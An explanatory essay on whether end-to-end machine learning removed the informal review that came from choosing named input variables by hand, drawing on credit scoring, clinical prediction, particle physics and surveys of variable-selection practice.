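# Did end-to-end learning remove an informal safety review from machine learning practice?

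## Hand-chosen inputs and end-to-end training

A predictive model is a formula that turns information about a case into a score, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying or that a photograph shows a dog. Machine learning fits such formulas to past cases with known outcomes. For several decades, developers usually chose the formula's inputs in advance. A lender listed facts about the applicant, a hospital team picked a set of clinical measurements, and an engineer working with photographs designed a procedure for turning pixels into a manageable set of numbers. Since about 2012, end-to-end training has displaced much of this work. Developers give the model raw data, and the fitting procedure determines which patterns in the data affect the score.

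End-to-end training made models for images and speech far more accurate. It may also have removed an informal safety review: a check on what a model relies on that no rule requires and that happens as a by-product of ordinary work. Someone who has to write down every input at least has a chance to notice a bad one. How much of a review this was depends on how people specified inputs by hand, which involved quite different kinds of work.

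### What people specify by hand

The clearest case is choosing named variables, which are inputs with a meaning that a person can state and judge, such as "history of asthma" or "age of oldest account". Someone who adds asthma to a model of pneumonia risk assumes that asthma is relevant to that risk, and a doctor can dispute the assumption. Asthma did make the risk estimates of one well-known pneumonia model misleading.

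People also make new variables from existing ones, for example by dividing a borrower's debt by income or grouping ages into bands. These steps rest on assumptions too. Using the ratio assumes that the same debt is less of a burden to a higher earner, and starting a band at 65 assumes that something changes around that age.

Designing a descriptor for pixels or sound is a different job. An image descriptor is a hand-designed formula that turns pixels into numbers without naming any object. SIFT, a widely used one, summarises the directions in which brightness changes around a point. The designer has to make sure the numbers stay stable when the light or the camera angle changes. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, illustrated the difficulty with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ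 in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can look nearly alike. A good descriptor has to ignore the pose and keep the small differences between the animals.

Designing a formula that turns an image into numbers takes real expertise, but the designer never has to decide whether snow in the background should count as evidence for "wolf". The formula converts the snow into numbers along with everything else. People have to consider whether a fact about the world should affect the score only when they choose and construct named variables, so that is the only step it clearly makes sense to call a review.

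Researchers did not usually make this distinction. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) grouped all such work under "feature engineering", which they described as a way to "take advantage of human ingenuity and prior knowledge". They objected that it was labor-intensive and that the learning algorithms of the day were weak. They wanted algorithms to depend on it less so that people could build new applications faster and make progress towards artificial intelligence.

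### From a weighted sum to a fitted function

The contrast is easier to see in symbols. Let s be the score and let x₁ to xₖ be named variables. The simplest model is a weighted sum:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

People choose the inputs x, and fitting sets the constant b and the weights w. If x₁ is the number of payments an applicant missed last year and w₁ is 0.8, each missed payment adds 0.8 to the score, whatever else is true of the applicant. Anyone can inspect that weight and object to it. A model is readable if people can directly inspect how it uses each input.

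Now let r stand for raw data, for instance every pixel value in a photograph. With hand-designed descriptors the score is still a weighted sum, but of formulas φ that engineers wrote before the fitting began:

s = b + w₁φ₁(r) + … + wₘφₘ(r)

End-to-end training replaces the fixed formulas with adjustable ones:

s = b + w₁h₁(r; θ) + … + wₘhₘ(r; θ)

Here θ is a further set of adjustable numbers, often many millions, that determine what each inner feature h responds to. Fitting adjusts b, w and θ together to minimize the average error over the training examples. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning more generally as applying gradient-based learning to a system as a whole. This requires every part of the system to be differentiable, so that a small change in any adjustable number has a calculable effect on the error.

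A gradient is the list of those effects. In outline, the computer takes a few examples, calculates whether raising each adjustable number slightly would increase or reduce the error, moves every number a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats with the next few examples. For the inner features, the calculation works backwards from the score using the chain rule of calculus. Suppose one inner feature is h = max(0, θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂), h is currently positive, its weight in the score is 2, and the first pixel has brightness r₁ = 0.5. Raising θ₁ by 0.01 then raises h by 0.005 and the score by 0.01. The procedure therefore raises θ₁ slightly if the score for this picture was too low and lowers it slightly if the score was too high. After many such changes, h responds to whatever combination of pixels helped to reduce the error.

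*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reported that in small networks, units that belong to neither the input nor the output "come to represent important features of the task domain". LeCun and colleagues write that in image networks with many layers, the first layer typically detects edges, the next detects small arrangements of edges, and later ones detect parts of familiar objects. No person picks these features, and training adjusts them only to reduce the error on the training examples. If a feature that responds to the dog and one that responds to the snow reduce that error equally, training does not favor either.

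Glasmachers says one merit of end-to-end training is that it helps to "take the human expert out of the loop". But the paper is mainly about cases where training the whole system at once goes badly. In one experiment, each module was a tiny network that had to reproduce one of ten symbols after compressing it into four units. A single module learned this easily. Each added module multiplied the training effort by roughly ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs hit a limit of a billion gradient computations without success. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to learn how its small world worked and, at the same time, how to plan five moves in it. Training both parts together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs, although each part learned easily on its own.

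Glasmachers admits that the examples are somewhat contrived and offers no general replacement for end-to-end training. Developers have since trained much larger networks end to end, so the experiments are weak evidence of a practical limit. The paper's passing remark about the roles of a network's parts matters more here. An engineer may intend one part for vision and another for planning, but nothing in the training ensures that either part performs its intended role, and it is hard to check whether it does.

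### How the practice changed

Credit scorecards and clinical risk rules are the oldest of these tools still in wide use. Each adds up points for a short list of named variables. Nobody could write a useful list of named variables for a photograph or a sound recording, so engineers in vision and speech built pipelines instead. A speech system computed hand-designed acoustic features, used them to identify phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and joined the phonemes into words and the words into a transcript. Specialists worked on every stage.

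Backpropagation, which made it possible to replace such pipelines, existed long before anyone could use it at scale. Several groups discovered it independently in the 1970s and 1980s. According to LeCun and colleagues, most vision and speech researchers were ignoring it by the late 1990s because they thought a system couldn't learn good features with little prior knowledge. Interest revived around 2006, and fast graphics processors then cut training times by a factor of ten or twenty.

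The best-known turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that hand-designed descriptors won in 2010 and 2011. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012 with a network of 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on the raw red, green and blue values of each pixel and described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). All five guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used a hand-designed descriptor called Fisher vectors. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained human, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

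People still made design choices in these systems. *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* points out that the 2012 network had built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These are judgements about images in general, much like those behind a descriptor, and they do not specify which objects should count.

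Speech recognition also moved toward end-to-end training. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) trained one network to turn sound into letters, without a phoneme dictionary or "even the concept of a 'phoneme.'" On a set of noisy recordings, it got 19.1% of words wrong, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system. The network received spectrograms (the power at each frequency over time) rather than raw sound, and a separate language model corrected its spelling. For text, Bengio and colleagues cited a single system in 2012 that shared learned features across several tasks, including parsing and recognizing names. The large language models of the following decade extended this approach into foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

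End-to-end learning came later to hospital records and bank transactions, where it competed directly with models built on named variables. In 2018 *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* said that the usual extraction of curated variables "discards the vast majority of information in each patient's record". Its models used the entire records of 216,221 patients, nearly 47 billion data points, and predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

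By 2026 such models had become very large. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model from the health-records company Epic that predicts the next event in a patient's chart and draws on a database of more than 300 million patients. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models trained at the online bank Revolut on raw banking events, for uses including credit scoring and fraud detection. *CADENCE* (2026) reports that Revolut's training data contained 24 billion events from 26 million users, and lists comparable models at Visa, Nubank and Featurespace.

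The "raw" inputs to these systems also reflect some human choices. The builders of Epic's model defined a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens for medical events, and they set the bands for blood pressure and weight partly on clinical advice. But they included every medical procedure that the database records at least 10,000 times, so nobody had to argue that a procedure was relevant to any particular prediction.

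### Where named variables remain standard

Lending is the clearest case. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) still describes weighted-sum models as the reference for regulators and industry. Gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, is the usual choice for the most accurate scorecards. The paper compares 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, and two recent foundation models for tables, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results.

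All these methods work on tables whose columns somebody has defined. A lender can therefore move from a weighted sum to a foundation model and keep the same list of named variables. The lender still knows what goes into the model, but can no longer see directly how each variable affects the score.

Even lenders that train on raw transactions tend to keep a list of hand-chosen variables. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the Brazilian bank Nubank that processes each customer's transactions in sequence, with amounts sorted into 21 bins. The developers combined it with a second network that uses conventional named variables, because some important facts about a borrower are available only in that form. The combination raised AUC by a relative 1.25%, which would take a model from 0.80 to 0.81, and Nubank deployed it to all customers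 in one of its markets.

Practice in medicine is more mixed. *FHIR-Former*, a 2025 paper on hospital prediction, reports that many existing models still depend on manually selected inputs. The 2026 review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* describes a move from boosted trees that use hand-compiled summaries, such as the trend in a patient's blood sugar, to models that use the whole record. If end-to-end training did remove a review, it has done so only recently and partially in lending and medicine, the two fields where people had been choosing named variables.

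### How a high test score can mislead

A hypothetical bank wants to predict default from scanned loan files. It has 10,000 old files, picks 1,000 at random as a test set, and trains a model on the other 9,000. In the test set, 100 borrowers defaulted and 900 repaid. The bank's collections office rescans most files that reach it, and its scanner leaves a faint grey line in the margin. The line appears on 90 of the defaulted files. It also appears on 90 of the repaid files, because those 90 borrowers fell behind before catching up. The trained model gives a high score to any page with the line and a low score to any page without it.

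The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulted file as riskier than a random repaid one, with ties counting half. The model ranks the pair correctly when only the defaulted file has the line, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The files tie when both or neither have the line, which has probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which is very good. When the bank runs the model on new applications, none has the line because none has been through the collections office. Every applicant gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

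The link between the line and default is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the data at hand but will not hold, or should not be relied on, where people use the model. In statistics, the term has a narrower meaning, a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom judge a correlation by whether it is causal. They object to one because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm.

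There is good reason to depart from the statistical meaning, because one thing can help predict another without causing it. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, though neither causes the other. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) offers a formal definition that starts from an attribute that does not help predict the correct label. That definition covers the grey line but leaves out an input such as race, which a lender should not use even though it may well predict default in the lender's records.

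A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that deliberately produced one by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had been sorting by position.

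No test on pictures with the original arrangement could have exposed this, because a rule based on position and a rule based on shape give the same answers on those pictures. The bank's 1,000 held-back files have the same defect. An external test, which uses data from a place or time that supplied no training data, could help if the pattern is absent from that data. Files from another bank would work unless that bank's collections office had the same scanner.

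A proxy is an input that predicts partly because it stands in for something else, as a postcode may stand in for race or income. Leakage occurs when the training inputs contain information that would not be available, or mean the same thing, when people use the model. The grey line is both a shortcut and leakage, because it records something that happened after the loan went wrong.

Careful developers look for leakage even when they let training choose the features. For Epic's model, Nagarathnam and colleagues timestamped each laboratory result when the laboratory reported it, not when a nurse took the sample, so that the model could not train on results before a doctor would have had them. Leakage can also occur without images or long records. A column headed "calls from collections office" would carry much the same information into an ordinary scorecard, though anyone on the project could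 read the heading.

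## The argument that a safety check was lost

A heading such as "calls from collections office" protects a lender only if somebody reads it, sees the problem and takes the column out. The argument that end-to-end training removed a safety check assumes that people used to do this fairly often. It has four premises:

1. Choosing inputs made people deliberate about what a model should rely on.
2. That deliberation caught many spurious correlations.
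3. End-to-end training removed the occasion for it.
4. Nothing equivalent took its place.

The claim that developers deliberated over inputs could be refuted by records showing that most of them used whatever columns the database had, or let software keep the columns that raised the test score. A published paper that gives no reasons for its list of inputs is weaker evidence, because a team can discuss an input at length without writing any of it down.

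The second premise, that people who deliberated over inputs caught the bad ones, would be weaker if models with carefully discussed inputs relied on spurious correlations about as often as other models do, or if few people objected when experimenters showed them a bad input. It is the hardest of the four premises to test because an input rejected in a meeting never causes a failure and usually leaves no record. People may also have rejected good inputs, which would count against the practice even if the premise is true.

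Developers sometimes still have to decide what a model may rely on, for instance when they crop images or pick sensors. In those cases, end-to-end training did not remove the occasion for an informal safety review. It also removed nothing where no such occasion existed, as with image descriptors, whose designers never made these decisions.

Refuting the last premise requires showing that newer tests, explanation tools or audits catch shortcuts about as well as the old deliberation did, not just that companies use them.

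### What would count as a review

A habit should meet four conditions to count as a safety review. A person has to decide whether the model uses an input. That person has to ask whether the input is relevant, not only whether it makes the model more accurate. They have to know the field. If they reject the input, the model has to change.

The bank whose scanner left a grey line on some loan files would have needed all of this. A developer who asked only about accuracy would have kept the line. A statistician who asked whether the line was relevant might have taken it for a harmless mark, while someone from the collections office would have known where it came from. Objecting to the line would have helped only if the bank then cropped the margins or rescanned the files. And because the bank trained its model on whole pages, nobody had to decide whether to include the margins.

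Chemical plants have formal reviews with similar requirements. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2022) warns against reviewing small changes less thoroughly and calls for qualified people from every discipline that a change affects. A plant's procedures require these reviews. Without such a procedure, an informal review lasts only as long as the ordinary work forces someone to make the decision.

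In *Theory In, Theory Out*, a guide to machine learning on social data, Radford and Joseph (2020) use "interpretability" for the question of what a model has learned and how well, and "explainability" for the question of what in the world led the model to learn it. Someone can answer both questions without asking whether the model ought to rely on what it learned. That question is easier to ask when the model is readable, but people can still skip it.

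If the informal review happened, it was because nobody could fit a model without first listing its inputs. Debugging, by contrast, starts from a symptom, such as a wrong answer or a poor score, and a shortcut that raises the test score produces no symptom until conditions change. A formal audit happens because a rule or contract requires it, and it usually produces a document.

A line on a credit scorecard can meet all four conditions. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described its methods in a comment published with *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). The company's engineers made the score fall as certain measures of late payment rose. They also adjusted the weights of some variables to make up for known weaknesses in the data. Lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before the company could use it, which added a formal review to the informal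 one. But the engineers picked variables by how much each one helped to separate good borrowers from bad, while also checking results on the test sample. They could add a line for its accuracy and might consider its relevance only later, when they adjusted its weight.

A list of variables is a weaker safety check when software has chosen it. *Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper, describes a program that generates new input variables for tabular data by combining well-understood mathematical functions. The paper notes that a domain expert can analyze the results, but the model runs just as well without that analysis, so the list gets a review only if somebody insists on one. Such software is older than deep learning. Hoadley reported in 2001 that Fair, Isaac was already screening very large sets of variables with genetic algorithms, which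 search by recombining the best candidates found so far. In another comment in the same issue, the statistician David Cox wanted colleagues to avoid automatic selection if they could, and otherwise to check carefully how it affected their conclusions. Named variables therefore don't guarantee a review, and some developers were letting software choose the variables before they began using learned features.

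Whether cropping a photograph counts as a review depends on the developer's aim. A developer who trims every picture to the outline of the animal to save computing time has not considered relevance at all. The same crop meets every condition if the developer knows that wolves often appear in snowy pictures and wants to keep snow from counting as evidence for "wolf". End-to-end training allows this kind of review, but the review is coarse because the crop removes only what lies outside the frame. It does not determine whether a collar or a patch of snow between the animal's legs counts as evidence.

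### Five minutes per input

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each input, enough to ask what the variable means, who recorded it and whether the model should use it, reviewing 46 variables would take about 4 hours. Reviewing 3,956 would take about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Researchers have built clinical models with variable lists of both lengths.

Five minutes per variable is a guess, and a four-person meeting would use four times as many working hours. Still, a team can get through the short list in an afternoon and will probably skim the long one. A reviewer who considers variables one at a time can miss a problem that arises only when two of them occur together, but even the short list contains 1,035 pairs, which would take another 86 hours to review.

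A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Discussing each for five minutes would take about 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work. The main obstacle, though, is that a single pixel value has no meaning of its own to discuss. The red value of the pixel in row 90, column 112 may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next.

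The number of meanings can be much smaller than the number of inputs. In a simplified example, Hoadley starts with 24 numbers for each credit-card customer (12 monthly bills and 12 payments). The engineers derived thousands of variables from them, such as how often in the last six months the customer was more than two months late, and kept about 100. They divided each variable into about ten ranges and fitted a separate scorecard to each of about ten groups of customers, giving about 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 features. At five minutes each, reviewing the features would take 833 hours, while discussing the 100 variables would take just over eight.

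Having a name for every input doesn't help much if people can learn little from the names. Breiman fitted one model to 4,682 gene measurements from 81 lymphoma samples. A review would have taken 390 hours, or about five minutes per gene, and even a specialist would probably have had nothing to say about most of them.

The argument is therefore most plausible for fairly short lists of variables that people understand. People probably could not review long lists this way even before end-to-end training arrived.

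### Authors who hold parts of the argument

Nobody appears to have published all four premises as a single argument. The philosophers Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) come closest in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. They compare two ways of predicting psychiatric disorders from brain scans. With older methods, researchers picked measurements such as cortical thickness because neuroscience gave them reason to think these mattered. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, computes its own features from the pixels, and its builders need no neuroscience for this step. Termine and colleagues call such work "theory-indifferent". They add that engineers at AI centres now build models for several fields at once while knowing little or nothing about those fields.

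This supports the premises that people once deliberated and that end-to-end training removed the occasion to do so. The paper does not claim that the older choices kept out any errors. It also finds that knowledge of the field still enters in other ways. Experts decide how to organise the databases, and afterwards they compare what a model has learned with what they already know. For example, the developers of a classifier for cancer mutations compared its results with a standard catalogue of biological processes, and processes with known links to cancer scored high. Termine and colleagues warn that such a comparison does not ensure that a model is reliable. A model could pass it and still rely on a shortcut.

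Radford and Joseph are more worried about errors. They argue that an input can improve a model's score without helping anyone tell a genuine signal from a spurious one. Their example is predicting who will return to prison. The records list arrests and convictions, which depend on the police and courts as well as on the person's behavior. A model that leaves out either influence can be badly specified and still perform well. They conclude that researchers must set out a theory of the causes in advance, because they cannot know which inputs to include without one.

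Radford and Joseph note that this view conflicts with claims that deep learning models are "featureless". Programs that find the names of people and places in text once needed a part-of-speech tag for every word. Newer networks don't, but someone still decides whether they receive words or single characters, usually without treating it as a decision about what should count. Radford and Joseph complain that researchers have typically judged inputs by performance, with or without deep learning. They do not say that earlier practice was better, and their complaint is evidence against the premise that choosing inputs made people deliberate.

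Two particle physicists, Shimmin and Nachman, raise a related problem with networks that get better accuracy from nearly raw detector data. In *Deep learning with low-level features*, a poster abstract for a workshop at MIT, they say that nobody can practically validate all the correlations among so many numbers. Physicists usually check one summary quantity at a time, but the network doesn't receive those summaries. Shimmin and Nachman also say that inputs based on physics steer the training towards sensible solutions.

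Nachman and Shimmin tested this in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics* (2019) using simulated jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. The networks had to distinguish jets that came from a Z boson, a heavy, short-lived particle, from ordinary jets. One network received four quantities defined by physicists, including the jet's mass, and reached an AUC of 0.79. Another received the momentum and direction of up to 64 particles per jet, about 200 numbers, and reached 0.88.

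Physicists train such networks on simulations, which are never exactly right. To find out how much an unnoticed error could matter, Nachman and Shimmin trained another network to alter the jets very slightly, so that Z-boson jets would look ordinary while the mass and momentum of ordinary jets would stay almost unchanged. The usual checks still showed good agreement, but the statistical strength of a discovery was off by about 25% for the network with 200 inputs and about 15% for the one with four.

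These figures are close to a worst case, since a real simulation error would rarely be so damaging. The four physics quantities did not give complete protection either. Under a simpler attack that could also affect ordinary jets, both networks lost about 30%. When the 200-input network's training was stopped early, at the point where it was only as accurate as the four-quantity network, the attack had almost no effect on it. Some of the accuracy it gained with further training therefore probably came from fine correlations that physicists cannot check.

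The experiment is more about testing than deliberation. Physicists can compare a jet's mass with real data, which would be useful even if nobody had ever debated whether to include the mass. Other physicists were more optimistic about raw data. Usai's *End-to-end particle and event identification at the Large Hadron Collider*, presented in the same room at MIT in July 2019, describes a method that learns directly from detector readings. *What is AI, what is it not, how we use it* (2025) reports continuing reluctance among particle physicists to use AI too widely because it makes an analysis less transparent, although the field has used such techniques for more than three decades.

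### The case for choosing less

Breiman thought that statisticians relied far too much on models they had specified in advance. In Breiman's account, most statisticians assumed a formula for how the data arose, while a small minority treated that process as unknown and judged a model by its accuracy on test data. Breiman sided with the minority. The older advice was to reduce the inputs to a few good ones, but Breiman argued that this throws away information and that, for newer methods, when it comes to variables, "the more the better".

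Short lists of variables can also be arbitrary. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, an earlier analyst had identified four of the 19 variables as important. Two statisticians then repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the patients, and none of the four was selected more than 60% of the time. Breiman's random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, used all 19 variables and was wrong in 12.3% of cases, compared with 17.4% for a weighted-sum model.

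This is good evidence against trusting a list produced by a statistical procedure. It is weaker evidence against a doctor's decision to leave out a variable because it makes no medical sense, which is the kind of choice the safety argument is about. Breiman sometimes relied on subject knowledge too. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds, he used the known signs of chlorine in the measurements to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree, which was right 95% of the time.

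The weak point in Breiman's position is its dependence on test data. The bank's grey line, for example, would have passed his test easily. Cox replied that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. Hoadley pointed out that a test set is usually a random sample of the current population, and the population changes. Fair, Isaac limited the influence of individual variables partly because of such changes.

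*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a reinforcement learning researcher, extends the case against human choices to 70 years of AI research. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search, as did Go programs two decades later. Statistical speech recognition beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers discarded SIFT and other hand-designed features. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. He argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, but methods that can use increasing amounts of computation eventually perform better.

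Sutton judges systems by how well they perform and does not discuss what they rely on. The history in his essay could be entirely accurate, and end-to-end training could still have removed a check. That history would also explain why developers gave up the check, since deliberation takes time and a competitor who skips it may get a better score. The survey *Automated data processing and feature engineering for deep learning and big data* (2024) lists heavy dependence on domain expertise as a drawback of the traditional methods, but a safety review has to depend on that expertise.

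### Choices that moved elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that people who train networks on huge data sets still supply knowledge, because they assemble the data, write the labels and design the network. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that the human contribution has gone. If he is right, the occasion for deliberation may have moved to those tasks.

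But writing labels involves a different decision from choosing inputs. The label "stop sign" gives the correct answer but doesn't specify which parts of the picture should lead to it. In one of Brooks's own examples, a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, Brooks says, because they know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. Whoever labelled the training pictures presumably knew this too, but couldn't put it in a label.

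Sensors also involve choices. Warden, in *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, notes that the "raw" pixels in a training set have already been through a good deal of processing. Software fills in missing colour values, corrects for the tint of the light and adjusts brightness to suit the human eye. Warden also worked with a team whose network recognised gestures from a motion sensor. When supply problems forced the team to change the sensor, the network's results got worse. The original sensor combined its readings into an estimate of the device's orientation, and the replacements did this less well, with delays and drift. The team recovered much of the lost accuracy by feeding the network the uncombined readings.

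In this case, the sensor's manufacturer chose the inputs, knowing nothing about the gestures. The team didn't fully understand what the sensor was doing until they had to replace it. That choice was hardly a review, since nobody who knew the task had decided that orientation was the right input.

Warden had a better experience with a model that recognised the movements of a magic wand. The sensor's output was six wavy curves, and Warden could not tell from them whether a volunteer had made the right gesture. Warden therefore reconstructed the wand's path and drew it, and could then check the training examples by eye. Feeding the drawings to the model also made it more accurate. This is one engineer's account of one small model, but building a meaningful input by hand led the engineer to check data they had been unable to judge before.

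## How people chose inputs when they had to

Medical researchers publish the variables in their models and often say how they chose them. Other researchers have reviewed hundreds of these papers and counted how often each method was used. These counts are a fairly direct test of whether choosing inputs made people deliberate about what a model should rely on, because a researcher can avoid deliberating by letting a statistical test choose.

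### Selection by statistical test

Forward selection starts with an empty model. At each step, the software tries every remaining candidate variable and adds the one with the smallest p-value, if that p-value is below a cut-off, usually 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if the variable were unrelated to the outcome. Backward elimination starts with all the candidates and removes the one with the largest p-value, repeating until every remaining variable meets the cut-off. Stepwise selection can both add and remove variables. *Factors associated with initiation of pharmacological therapy and treatment changes*, a study of patients whose hearts race when they stand up, used six versions of these procedures for each of its questions because each version has its own weaknesses. Many researchers begin with univariable screening, which tests each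 candidate against the outcome separately and discards the ones that fail.

None of these steps requires anyone to know what a variable means. Suppose the bank with the grey line on some of its loan files had asked a clerk to record the line in a yes-or-no column. Of the 1,000 test files, 180 had the line, and 90 of those ended in default. Only 10 of the other 820 did. The chi-square test, a standard test of association, gives a value of 390 for these numbers, and any value above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05. Forward selection would probably add the line first, even if the columns were labelled A to Z.

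Testing many candidates also lets some pass by luck. If a team screens 30 useless variables, unrelated to one another, at the 0.05 level, it should expect one or two to pass, and the chance that at least one does is 79%. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for people who assess such models, warns that screening favors predictors with a "large but spurious association with the outcome". The warning applies mainly to small samples, where chance produces links that look strong but would disappear in fresh data from the same source. The grey line would still pass on fresh data from the same source, and a larger sample would only make its p-value smaller.

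Guidance on statistics often favors having experts choose the variables before anyone looks at the outcomes. According to *Enhanced Risk Stratification for Children and Young Adults*, a report on childhood leukemia, choosing by expertise best preserves the statistical properties of the later estimates and tests. This is the usual reason for the advice, and it has little to do with catching bad inputs. A team could follow the advice to keep its p-values valid without asking whether an input might mislead, although it would at least have to consult someone who knew the disease.

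### Causes and predictions

Whether researchers need a view about causes to choose variables depends on their purpose. Dyer (2025), in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, separates studies of causes from prediction models. Someone studying whether coffee causes lung disease has to allow for smoking, because smoking causes lung disease and smokers may drink more coffee. Smoking is a confounder, a variable that would distort the estimated effect if the study ignored it, and recognizing one takes some view about what causes what. The aim of a prediction model is to find a set of variables that doctors can use in practice and that together predict the outcome best. A researcher can look for that set without any opinion about causes.

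In epidemiology, choosing variables from prior knowledge has become more common. In 2008, 28% of 300 papers chose them this way, 20% used stepwise procedures, 15% kept a variable if removing it changed the main estimate enough, and 35% did not describe their method. By 2015, half of 292 papers relied on prior knowledge or causal diagrams and only 9% on stepwise procedures, while 37% gave too little detail to classify. *Recent Methodological Trends in Epidemiology* (2024) found that in 2019 most papers in four major journals used knowledge of the subject to fix their variables in advance, and that fewer selected them from the data than in earlier reviews.

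This trend is evidence against the idea that people everywhere have deliberated less over inputs since deep learning arrived. But most of these papers estimated the effect of some exposure on health, which required researchers to account for confounders. They therefore provide little evidence about how people choose inputs when they only want a good prediction.

In *A survey of variable selection methods in two Chinese epidemiology journals*, Liao and Lynn (2010) examined 287 papers from 2004, 2006 and 2008 that reported how they selected variables. In 51 papers the task was to choose confounders, and 45 of these used criteria such as prior knowledge or personal judgement. The other 236 had different aims, such as finding independent predictors of a disease, and 231 of them selected variables by statistical association.

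The researchers left the selection to a test, even though their variables had names and most of the studies had only about 10 to 30 candidates. At five minutes each, a team could have discussed 30 variables in two and a half hours, so the length of the list did not prevent a review. Liao and Lynn suggest that the main causes of this practice were lack of training and loose regulation. They add that some researchers may use deficient methods because they are easy and journals seem to accept them.

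### How developers of prediction models chose

The strongest evidence for deliberation comes from leading medical journals. For *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* (2012), Bouwmeester, Zuithoff and colleagues hand-searched the 2008 issues of six of these journals. They found 71 prediction studies, 65 of which involved selecting predictors. In 39 of the 65, or 60%, the researchers took candidates from earlier literature, and in 19 they used clinical reasoning or a hypothesis stated in advance. Some did both. Only ten used univariable screening to decide what to include. In 27 studies, the researchers kept every predictor they had put in the model, whether or not it was statistically significant.

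This supports the premise, with some limits. Researchers who take a variable from the literature may have read the earlier work critically, or they may have copied a list. Most of the studies were looking for factors associated with an outcome, and only 14 developed a model. For 82 of the 124 models that Bouwmeester and colleagues examined on this point, the papers also didn't report how many candidate variables the researchers had started with. Readers of those papers could see which variables were kept, but couldn't tell how many had been rejected or why.

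Reviews of particular diseases give a less favorable picture. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* covers how 43 studies chose variables for their analyses. Sixteen kept only variables that passed univariable screening, and five more combined screening with the investigators' own choices. Four relied on previous literature, two with a few additions by the investigators. Eleven used every candidate variable.

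More specialized reviews found similar habits. In *Electronic health record-based prediction models for in-hospital adverse drug event diagnosis*, 68% of the studies that discussed how they narrowed their candidate predictors used univariable screening, and 11% used expert opinion. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* covers women who had diabetes in pregnancy. Five of its studies chose candidates from prior knowledge, six used every available predictor, and the remaining six screened predictors one at a time.

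Newer methods change the statistical test but add no assumptions about how the world works. In *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension*, 12 of 17 papers combined univariable tests with a joint analysis, and five used the lasso. The lasso fits all the weights together but penalizes large ones, so many weights become exactly zero and their variables drop out. It usually handles chance associations better than repeated testing does, but it would keep the bank's grey line. Stepwise selection is also still used. *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data* (Vey, Heinze and Kieser, 2026) included it as the traditional method in a comparison with gradient boosting and other machine learning methods.

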